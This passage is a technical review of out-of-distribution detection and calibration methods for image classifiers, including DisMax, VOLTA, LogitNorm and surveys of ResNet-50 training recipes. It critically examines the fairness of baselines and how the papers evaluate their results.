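DisMax's last layer and score improved calibration and detection but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Adding mixed images raised accuracy by 3.8 points, but ECE rose by about one point and AUROC on ImageNet-O fell by 6.2 points. With WRN-28-10, mixed images also raised accuracy, from 65.8% to 68.8%, but raised ECE from 1.12% to 2.56% and lowered AUROC from 81.1% to 73.8%. A DisMax user working with these images therefore has to choose between the most accurate version and the one with better calibration and detection.

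This is a trade-off within one method, and even the version with mixed images compares well with ordinary training. On ResNet-34 it was better at classification and both kinds of detection, and the difference in ECE was within the error margins. But on WRN-28-10 its ECE was clearly worse than the ordinary network's 1.56%.

On CIFAR-100, the mixed images had a different effect on detection. The table gives the share of OOD images that WRN-28-10 correctly rejected when it accepted 95% of ID images:

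| Training | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 21.8% | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| IsoMax+ | 19.0% | 66.9% | 61.8% |
| DisMax without mixed images | 20.7% | 83.5% | 91.0% |
| DisMax with mixed images | 24.6% | 96.3% | 65.6% |

Mixed images made CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet easier to detect but house numbers much harder. In networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, they made near-OOD data harder to detect. Mixed images therefore don't consistently improve or worsen detection.

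The gain in accuracy is easier to trace, because it appears only with mixed images. These are a form of data augmentation (creating extra training images from existing ones) and do not require a distance-based last layer. IsoMax+, which has the same loss as DisMax without mixed images, was slightly less accurate than ordinary softmax on all three CIFAR-100 networks. On CIFAR-10, Macêdo and colleagues used DisMax without mixed images for the DenseNet, and its accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 95.2% for softmax.

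A control for DisMax would be an ordinary softmax network trained with mixed images. Macêdo and colleagues trained one, a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, but reported only its OOD detection. It rejected 36.4% of Tiny ImageNet photographs, compared with 20.6% without mixed images, and did about equally well on CIFAR-10. If its accuracy also rose by about three points, the distance-based layer contributed nothing to DisMax's accuracy.

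On full ImageNet with an 18-layer ResNet, DisMax left accuracy almost unchanged (69.6%, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary network) and raised AUROC on ImageNet-O from 52.4% to 75.8%. But ImageNet-O consists of images that fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so part of the gain may come from DisMax making different mistakes. There is no ECE for this experiment.

### How fair is the comparison with rivals?

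Macêdo and colleagues trained the ordinary, IsoMax+ and DisMax networks themselves with the same settings. They copied the results for Scaled Cosine, Generalized ODIN, DUQ, SNGP and ensembles from earlier papers, so differences in training can look like differences between methods.

For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the DisMax comparison lists accuracies of 78.5% for Scaled Cosine, 79.9% for the ordinary network and 83.0% for DisMax. But Techapanurak and colleagues, who trained the Scaled Cosine network, used a weight decay of 0.0005, five times that of Macêdo and colleagues, and their ordinary network reached 81.04%. Scaled Cosine therefore lost 2.5 points against the ordinary network from its own study, and DisMax's gain of 3.1 points was over a weaker baseline.

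The calibration figures have a similar problem. Macêdo and colleagues fitted a temperature for the networks they trained, but the copied figures did not go through this step. The ordinary WRN-28-10 had an ECE of 8.5% on CIFAR-100 in the SNGP experiments, while Macêdo and colleagues report 2.72% for theirs after temperature scaling. The 11.9% they list for DUQ might also be much lower after recalibration. SNGP's 2.5% already ties with DisMax's 1.43% under the paper's rule because its error margin is so large, and SNGP did better on near OOD data, with an AUPR of 80.1% against DisMax's 76.0%.

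Macêdo and colleagues may also have fitted the temperature on the same images they used to report ECE. They chose the temperature that minimised ECE on "the validation set", but CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with no validation set. Macêdo's thesis also describes building the OOD tests by adding OOD images to the "validation sets", so in both works the phrase seems to mean the official test images. If so, the reported ECE is too low, because they chose the temperature to minimise it on those same images.

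This would favour all the networks trained for the paper over the rivals whose results were copied. It should matter less for the comparison between ordinary softmax and DisMax, which had the same advantage. A single temperature cannot overfit 10,000 images much, but the ECE differences on CIFAR-10 are below 0.1 points, so even a small bias could change the ranking.

The two accounts also differ on the weight of the mixed-image term. Macêdo and colleagues write that the weight was always 1 and that DisMax needs no tuning. Macêdo's thesis describes choosing the weight that gives the lowest ECE after temperature scaling. If that choice also used the test images, it would add to the bias.

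The comparison also favors DisMax in its choice of OOD score. On the CIFAR networks, the composite score worked best for far OOD data and MSP for near OOD data, so DisMax is scored with whichever suits each dataset. Users do not know in advance which kind of OOD input will arrive. Macêdo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the composite score was always better on the larger images. The ordinary networks were scored only with MSP, although other post-hoc scores often do better.

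Some of the most impressive detection results may come from tests that are too easy. A WRN-28-10 network trained on CIFAR-100 with DisMax had an AUROC of 99.4% on Tiny ImageNet photographs, but it rejected only 24.6% of CIFAR-10 images at the usual threshold. The Tiny ImageNet photographs had been shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, which can leave traces in the pixels, and a network may be detecting these traces instead of unfamiliar objects.

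### Controlling the length of logits and features

Two related methods also try to stop length from inflating confidence. LogitNorm, which Wei, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022, normalizes the whole vector of logits $z$ in the training loss:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{z}{\tau\lVert z\rVert}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant. Only the direction of the logits then affects the loss, so the network can no longer lower it by making them larger.

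The constant $\tau$ serves the same purpose as the factor of 10 in IsoMax+. With ten classes and a logit vector of length one, the top logit can exceed all the others by at most 1.05. The highest possible confidence is therefore 24% with $\tau = 1$, but almost 100% with $\tau = 0.04$.

Applying this normalization to a trained network doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. During training, it changes the gradients and therefore the features, so accuracy could rise or fall. Calibration still needs a separate check because the loss doesn't constrain the length of the logits. Users should fit a temperature before applying ordinary softmax to the unnormalized logits of the trained network.

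Geometric sensitivity decomposition, which Tian, Yung and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps some of the information in the length of the feature vector. It splits this length into a constant part, which mainly lowers the training loss, and a part that varies with the input. It treats the angle between the features and the class weights in a similar way. Suppose the feature vector has a length of 10 for a clear image and 8 for a damaged one, and the constant part is 7. Subtracting the constant part leaves 3 and 1, so the damaged image's length is now two thirds below the clear image's instead of one fifth below, and its confidence can fall much further.

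This method mainly aims to improve calibration on shifted data. Its benefit for OOD detection depends on whether unfamiliar inputs have shorter features, which the training loss does not guarantee. IsoMax+, by contrast, discards feature length completely, so it cannot use any useful information that length carries about whether an input is unfamiliar.

### Calibration in One Go

*Calibration in One Go* (October 2026) justifies its slower last layer with a two-level problem. A "leader", the last layer, should choose its weights $a$ on the assumption that a "follower", the rest of the network, will respond with the best possible weights $b$. In practice, both use the same loss $L$ on the same training images, and then the two levels reduce to one:

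$$\min_a\Bigl(\min_b L(a,b)\Bigr) = \min_{a,b} L(a,b).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary training objective, so the method's benefits must come from the path that training takes and where it stops.

For the 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, adding ECE and some alternatives to the earlier results gives a fuller picture. ECE uses ten bins, and the OOD score is MSP:

| Training, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
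|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.04% | 26.56% | 71.92% |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 65.04% | 18.88% | 73.23% |
| Label smoothing | 65.76% | 4.06% | 74.35% |
| Slower last layer | 70.46% | 8.00% | 68.50% |
| Slower classifier with extra layers | 64.77% | 4.04% | 73.92% |

The slower last layer gave the best accuracy and the worst detection, although its AUROC varied by more than two points between runs. With extra layers, the gain in accuracy disappeared, but ECE and AUROC were better than the ordinary network's.

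Label smoothing had better averages than ordinary training on all three measures, but it lowered AUROC from 83.97% to 72.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.78% to 80.58% on SVHN. Improving all three measures on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method avoids trade-offs in general.

The slower last layer's gain in accuracy did not carry over to WRN-28-10 either. Accuracy fell from 91.33% to 88.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.49% to 67.89% on CIFAR-100. But NLL improved on both datasets, falling from 2.33 to 1.19 on CIFAR-100.

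The networks being compared also differ in more than the last layer's learning rate. The ordinary networks used a learning rate of 0.0001. In the new method, the learning rate for the features started at 0.001 for the ResNet and 0.01 for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, both chosen on validation data. The learning rates then fell tenfold every ten epochs, so after 40 epochs they were a ten-thousandth of their starting values and the network barely changed during the remaining 260. This is effectively early stopping, which can limit overconfidence regardless of the last layer.

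An experiment with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 comes closer to isolating the effect, because the features had the same starting learning rate of 0.0001 in both cases. Accuracy rose from 73.51% to 74.97% and NLL fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Temperature scaling gave the ordinary network the same NLL, so the main benefit was about 1.5 points of accuracy. The paper does not report OOD detection for this network.

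Temperature scaling did suspiciously badly on CIFAR-100, as it did in Jordahn and Olmos's two-stage experiments. It left an ECE of 18.88%, compared with 4.62% for Mukhoti and colleagues' ordinary WRN-28-10, so the new method's calibration advantage may look larger than it is.

### VOLTA

*VOLTA* (April 2026) also classifies by the angle between normalized features and class prototypes. A frozen ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, turns each image into 512 features, and a small trainable network maps these to the space that contains the prototypes. VOLTA divides the cosines of the angles by a learned temperature, then fits another temperature after training to recalibrate the probabilities. Its OOD score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) computed with a separate fixed temperature of 0.1, so recalibration cannot change the OOD ranking.

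The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, with three runs per method. These are seven of its ten methods:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 87.7% | 1.00% | 80.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.2% | 1.85% | 84.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 87.0% | 2.68% | 77.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.5% | 4.50% | 85.6% |
| Taylor-Sensus (penalises spread among the logits) | 88.6% | 8.91% | 82.3% |
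| Hyperbolic classifier (distances in curved space) | 87.1% | 9.20% | 86.1% |
| SWAG (averages over random weights) | 88.4% | 9.35% | 79.8% |

VOLTA ranks first for calibration, third for accuracy and fifth for OOD detection. Some of the paper's descriptions are more favourable to VOLTA than its results are. The abstract gives the rivals' ECE as 4.4% to 10.2%, but five of the nine rivals in the full comparison are below 4.4%. The text also puts Monte Carlo dropout's ECE above 4%, but the table lists it as 1.85%. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, however, the text ranks VOLTA second to Taylor-Sensus at detecting house numbers, even though its own figures are 84.7% for VOLTA and 83.1% for Taylor-Sensus.

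The paper's claim of a trade-off between OOD detection and calibration rests partly on the mistake about Monte Carlo dropout. With the correct figure, Monte Carlo dropout ranks second for calibration and third for detection. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between good calibration and good detection is about −0.28. With so few methods, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

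The paper also reports that, for networks trained on CIFAR-100, only the Mahalanobis score and a mixture of Gaussians matched VOLTA at detecting random noise. Both methods estimate the density of the features, and both reportedly had very poor calibration on in-distribution data. But both are post-hoc scores, so any poor calibration comes from the classifier, and temperature scaling could reduce it without affecting detection.

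The table allows a rough estimate of this combination's performance, because the Mahalanobis and temperature-scaling rows use the same kind of network with the same training. The combination would have an accuracy of about 87%, an ECE of about 2.7% and an AUROC of about 86%, making it better than VOLTA at detection and somewhat worse at calibration. Much like DDU, it would use separate scores for the two tasks.

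Pretraining may also explain part of VOLTA's lead in calibration. VOLTA started from ImageNet features, while the rivals were small networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, VOLTA had higher accuracy than Taylor-Sensus, the most accurate rival (66.5% against 62.7%), and a lower ECE (1.69% against 3.13%). However, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution was also lower (68.7% against 72.4%). A fair test would give every method the same pretrained features.

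Tests of individual parts avoid this problem because they compare versions of VOLTA with one another. Making the trainable network shallower worsened both accuracy, which fell from 86.2% to 84.6%, and calibration, with ECE rising from 2.44% to 3.24%. Out-of-distribution detection did not change, with AUROC staying at 83.3%.

Another test does not clearly show a trade-off, though the paper concludes that the fitted temperature gives up some calibration for better detection. Removing what the paper calls adaptive temperature scaling lowered ECE from 2.44% to 0.72% and AUROC from 83.3% to 82.0%, but the change in AUROC was not statistically significant. The paper also describes this test in two ways, once as removing the final temperature fit and once as fixing the temperature during training. Only the second could have affected the OOD ranking, because a temperature fitted after training cannot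 affect an OOD score that has its own fixed temperature.

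## Surveys of many trained networks

Surveys compare dozens or hundreds of trained networks to see whether the more accurate ones are also better at OOD detection. They cover far more networks than any experiment on a single method, but the networks often differ in several ways at once.

### The belief that accuracy brings detection

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting new classes, although specialising in the training classes might have been expected to make them worse. They trained a small network on some classes of a dataset, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and used the remaining classes as OOD data. Across several small datasets and three training methods, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Part of this correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets, since handwritten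 digits are easier than photographs for both tasks.

Across trained ImageNet networks of many architectures, the correlation between accuracy and detection of new classes was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the training classes and 0.63 when they did not. Among ResNets alone it was at least 0.99, but ResNets differ mainly in size, and greater size may improve both accuracy and detection.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. Minimising a proper loss with unlimited data gives perfect calibration, so a network with fewer test errors should be better calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. The last step is doubtful, because a network that is well calibrated on in-distribution inputs can still have any level of confidence on other inputs.

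Their better evidence comes from an experiment on one small network trained on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing raised its accuracy, and its AUROC rose too.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, surveyed 525 public ImageNet classifiers, mostly with MSP as the score. They drew the OOD classes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that contains ImageNet. For each network, they sorted these classes by the average confidence the network gave them, then measured AUROC on groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty. The hardest classes included the viceroy butterfly, which every network mistook for a monarch more than half the time.

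Accuracy and average AUROC had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation at the various levels was only 0.34 to 0.43. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations shrink when all the networks have similar accuracy. But in the same group, OOD detection became more strongly correlated with how well a network's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. That correlation was 0.4 to 0.5 among all networks and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate fifth.

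Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, varied accuracy by training on wrong labels. They trained three architectures on 22 sets of labels, with up to 40% of the labels wrong, and saved two versions from each of three random starts. They tested the resulting 396 classifiers with 20 post-hoc detectors. Wrong labels usually made detection worse. With CIFAR-10, the reported AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 96.07% with clean labels to 86.74% with the worst human labels. With clothing photographs from shopping websites, however, it rose from 87.12% to 90.98%.

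Krumpl and colleagues report that *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found a negative correlation between accuracy and detection on large benchmarks. This is the opposite of what the 2021 survey found, though two of the researchers worked on both. The 2024 study included outlier exposure, which trains a network on extra images as examples of OOD data. This was the best method on standard benchmarks but performed poorly at larger scale. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the negative correlation comes from a narrow set of highly tuned networks.

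### Fifty-six versions of one network

In January 2026, Krumpl and colleagues published a survey that holds both the architecture and the training data fixed. It covers 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, none of them with OOD detection as a goal. The networks differ in how people trained them:

- One is the original baseline, with an accuracy of 76.19%.
- Fifteen come from a series on adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.
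- Twenty-two use various forms of data augmentation.
- Seven first learn features by comparing images with one another.
- Ten use elaborate modern recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy.
- One keeps its spatial filters at random values.

They tested every network with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets in four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and pictures of clothing) and synthetic (artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures).

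Detection improved with accuracy up to the baseline (rank correlation 0.38), then declined slightly as accuracy rose further (−0.082). Across all 56 networks the correlation was 0.04, which hides both trends.

The second correlation is so weak that accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank (the squared correlation is 0.007). The paper gives a p-value far below 0.001, but fewer than 30 networks are in this range. With so few networks, a correlation this weak could have such a small p-value only if the calculation treats every combination of network, detector and OOD dataset as a separate observation, although thousands of these observations share the same few networks.

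Pooling the combinations can also make a real decline look smaller, because differences between detectors and datasets add variation unrelated to accuracy. The paper also lists each network's average AUROC. Across the 26 networks above the baseline, the rank correlation between accuracy and this average is much stronger, at about −0.54. But it is close to zero among the 16 networks that remain when the ten elaborate recipes are excluded. The decline therefore seems to come from particular recipes rather than from high accuracy in general.

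The rise has a similar weakness. Most of the least accurate networks were adversarially trained, including four of the five with an accuracy below 65%. The fifth was trained on repainted photographs whose textures no longer match their objects. It was less accurate than one of the adversarially trained networks (60.2% against 62.9%) but had a higher average AUROC (84.7% against 79.9%), so low accuracy alone does not determine how badly a network detects OOD inputs.

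### From differences between networks to trade-offs within one

The adversarial networks form a series in which one setting varies, so they are better evidence about the effects of a training change than a correlation across the whole survey. The setting is the largest alteration allowed to each training image, measured here as the length of the vector of pixel changes:

| Allowed alteration | Accuracy | ECE | Average AUROC |
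|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 75.9% | 3.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.1 | 74.9% | 2.2% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 3.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 12.7% | 74.5% |

Accuracy and out-of-distribution detection (AUROC) fall together throughout, so this ingredient creates no trade-off between them. Alterations of up to 0.5 improve calibration (ECE) but lower the other two. Beyond 0.5, all three get worse. Temperature scaling might have achieved the same improvement in calibration without lowering accuracy or AUROC.

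Other networks in the survey suggest that some training changes can improve all three properties, while others improve only accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 3.5% | 88.9% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 2.7% | 89.5% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 41.3% | 74.3% |

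AutoAugment combines standard image edits, and AugMix blends several edited copies of the same image. Both did better than ordinary training on every measure, though the gains in AUROC are below one point and each result comes from a single network. MixUp blends two different images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. MixUp and AugMix reached almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by more than five points. TorchVision 2 uses MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing and stronger augmentation, and averages the weights over training. It has the highest accuracy in the survey but one of the lowest AUROCs.

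Much of TorchVision 2's high ECE of 41 points may be easy to correct. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the network's error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. The error rate is 19.1%, so at least 22 of the 41 points must come from underconfidence. A temperature below 1 could correct much of this, but it would not improve the network's poor detection by largest logit or by the distance between features.

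Across all the networks Krumpl and colleagues surveyed, ECE and AUROC had a correlation of −0.17, so better-calibrated networks tended to be slightly better detectors, the opposite of a trade-off. This correlation came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks, where it was −0.33. The other groups had little or no correlation.

### Why some recipes make detection worse

Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of the baseline, MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 networks. The features became more compressed in that order, with less variation, shorter vectors and fewer effective directions. The share of feature values close to zero was more than a hundred times higher in TorchVision 2 than in the baseline. This pattern differs from neural collapse, which describes how features cluster by class.

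Like feature collapse, compression can remove the differences that a detector relies on without harming accuracy. The table gives the FPR95 of two detectors with nature photographs from iNaturalist as OOD data:

| Network | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct cuts off unusually large feature values before computing an energy score. This works on the baseline because OOD images tend to produce a few extreme values in its features. The newer recipes change that pattern, and ReAct then performs worse than the largest logit instead of much better. Krumpl and colleagues found that scores based on distances or on relations between features, including the nearest-neighbour score, degraded less. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on four networks whose training differs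 in many respects. A direct test would have to change only the compression.

The results also complicate the earlier finding of Vaze and colleagues, who raised both accuracy and AUROC with some of the same techniques, including label smoothing and stronger augmentation. They used a small network with only 20 classes and calculated AUROC from its confidence or logits. The effect of a technique may depend on all of these.

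An analysis of variance, which divides the differences in AUROC among their possible sources, shows how much depends on the pairing of network and detector:

| Source of the differences | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Pairing of detector and OOD category | 5.30% |
| Pairing of network and OOD category | 3.39% |
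| All three together | 8.66% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

The pairing of network and detector accounts for more of the variation in results than the network and the detector do separately. The pairing's share rose to about a third when Krumpl and colleagues left out near OOD data, on which nearly every detector struggles. A researcher who tests a new training method with only one detector, or a new detector on only one network, may therefore find a trade-off that would not appear with another. Several detectors, including ReAct, did best or nearly best on the baseline, the kind of network their inventors probably used to develop them.

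Krumpl and colleagues ran a preliminary test on four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. They were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection, and detection methods that depend on particular feature values again did worst. This seems to contradict Galil and colleagues, who found that some vision transformers were the best of all at detection. Pretraining may explain part of the difference. Many vision transformers are pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and Galil and colleagues took their OOD classes from the same collection, so those networks may already have seen the supposedly new objects. Vaze and colleagues had raised this concern about a vision transformer that did unusually well in their tests.

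### Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Accuracy can raise a measured AUROC even when a network gets no better at recognising OOD inputs. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $A_{\text{right}}$ the AUROC for telling correctly classified ID inputs from OOD inputs, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the same for misclassified ID inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

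because a random ID input is correctly classified with probability $a$. If $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is lower than $A_{\text{right}}$, fewer errors mean a higher AUROC.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues drew attention to this problem. They found that most detectors confuse misclassified ID images with OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues repeated the test on their own networks. Besides MSP and the nearest-neighbour score, the table includes GRAM, which checks whether relations between features in many layers lie within the range seen in training for the predicted class:

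| AUROC for telling apart | MSP | Nearest neighbour | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and OOD inputs | 90.72% | 89.13% | 89.67% |
| Wrong answers and OOD inputs | 67.70% | 83.96% | 89.66% |
| Right and wrong answers | 84.75% | 63.15% | 50.03% |

With the MSP figures, the formula gives an AUROC of 80.4% at 55% accuracy and 85.2% at the baseline's 76.19%. The gain of almost five points comes entirely from fewer errors. With GRAM, the same change in accuracy would not affect the AUROC. This helps explain why surveys that relied on MSP found strong correlations, and why Krumpl and colleagues saw detection rise steeply with accuracy for MSP but only modestly for the nearest-neighbour score.

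On the baseline network, all 21 detectors did better than guessing at separating misclassified images from OOD images, which suggests that they detect more than errors. Combinations of network and detector that were good at separating correctly classified images from OOD images also tended to be good at separating misclassified ones, with a correlation of 0.87.

The table also shows that a good OOD score can be useless for finding errors. GRAM separates OOD inputs equally well from correctly and incorrectly classified inputs, but it is no better than chance at telling those two groups apart. MSP is good at finding errors but poor at separating them from OOD inputs.

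A single score would be perfect at both tasks if it ranked right answers first, errors on familiar inputs second and OOD inputs last. Such a score is difficult to build because it has to measure both how ambiguous an input is and how unfamiliar it is. For a network like those in the survey, a simple solution is to use MSP to detect errors and GRAM to detect OOD inputs. Both scores come from the same forward pass, and DDU separates the two tasks in a similar way.

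Some researchers treat error detection as a separate problem. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, noted that entropy depends only on the size of the class probabilities, not on which classes receive them. Their score is

$$S = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,$$

where a higher value means that an error is more likely. The weights $d_{ij}$ come from right and wrong predictions on held-out data, and are large for pairs of classes that often share probability when the network is wrong.

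Suppose a network gives 60% to cat and 40% to dog for one image, and 60% to cat and 40% to truck for another. Both predictions have the same entropy. If $d$ is 1 for cat and dog but 0.2 for cat and truck, the scores are 0.48 and about 0.10, so the first prediction is rated much more uncertain. In 11 of 20 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the score missed the smallest share of errors when it accepted 95% of correct predictions. Differences in AUROC were small.

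Dadalto and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that calibration methods are usually useless or even harmful for detecting errors. This is possible because error detection, like OOD detection, depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size.

### Choosing and combining scores

If results depend so much on the pairing of network and detector, predicting which detector suits a given network would be useful. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) attempt this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They vary the architecture, the training method, the training data and how far the OOD data are from the training data, which is more than Krumpl and colleagues vary.

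Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at finding errors in both convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNets) and vision transformers, but other scores were best at detecting OOD inputs. In convolutional networks, scores based on how far the top class led the others worked best for near OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for data further from the training distribution. In vision transformers, the best OOD scores mostly measured how much of an input's features lay outside the main directions of the training features. The division between error detection and OOD detection therefore extends well beyond ResNet-50.

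Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measurements of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors for each network. They fitted the predictor on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another, without any OOD data for the second. The gap in performance between the best detector on each shortlist and the best available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single detector. This comparison somewhat overstates the predictor's advantage, because a user still has to pick one detector from the shortlist.

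Another approach is to combine class confidence and distance in one score. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list several attempts, including NNGuide, SIRC and a 2026 method by Wei and Liu that combines distances to class prototypes with energy. Their own work explains why extra information about distance does not always help. For any change to a score, and leaving ties aside,

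$$\Delta\mathrm{AUROC} = P(\text{corrected pairs}) - P(\text{spoiled pairs}).$$

A corrected pair is an ID input and an OOD input that the change moves from the wrong order to the right one. A spoiled pair is the reverse. Suppose an ID input scores 0.6 and an OOD input 0.5, and the change raises them to 0.65 and 0.70. The ID input now looks more familiar, as intended, but the pair is spoiled because the OOD input now scores higher.

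Wang and Xiao observed this when they moved each input's features towards the nearest class before scoring them. One version improved AUROC on a validation set but consistently lowered it on other benchmarks. They also prove that reversing the order of even one pair of inputs must lower AUROC for some choice of ID and OOD data, so no combined score can improve on the original score for every kind of OOD data.

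A score that combines confidence with distance may also fail to find errors. In the survey of 56 networks, NNGuide was among the best OOD detectors on average. But Krumpl and colleagues report that, like GRAM, it was close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it uses classifier confidence.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, designed a score for both tasks from the start. Their method, MACS, works on a network that is already trained:

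1. It reduces the data passing through each chosen layer to a short vector.
2. It groups these vectors into clusters and records which classes usually occur in each cluster.
3. For a new input, it uses the clusters to estimate the class probabilities at every layer.
4. It compares this sequence of estimates with the typical sequence for the predicted class.

A familiar but misclassified image might look like one class in the early layers and another at the end, whereas an OOD image might match no typical sequence. Both would receive a low score. Capelli and colleagues report that MACS detects errors, OOD inputs and deliberately altered images better than existing methods on one convolutional network and one vision transformer. In the survey of ResNet-50s, detectors that excelled on one network often did much worse on another, so MACS is worth testing on networks with other training recipes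 too.
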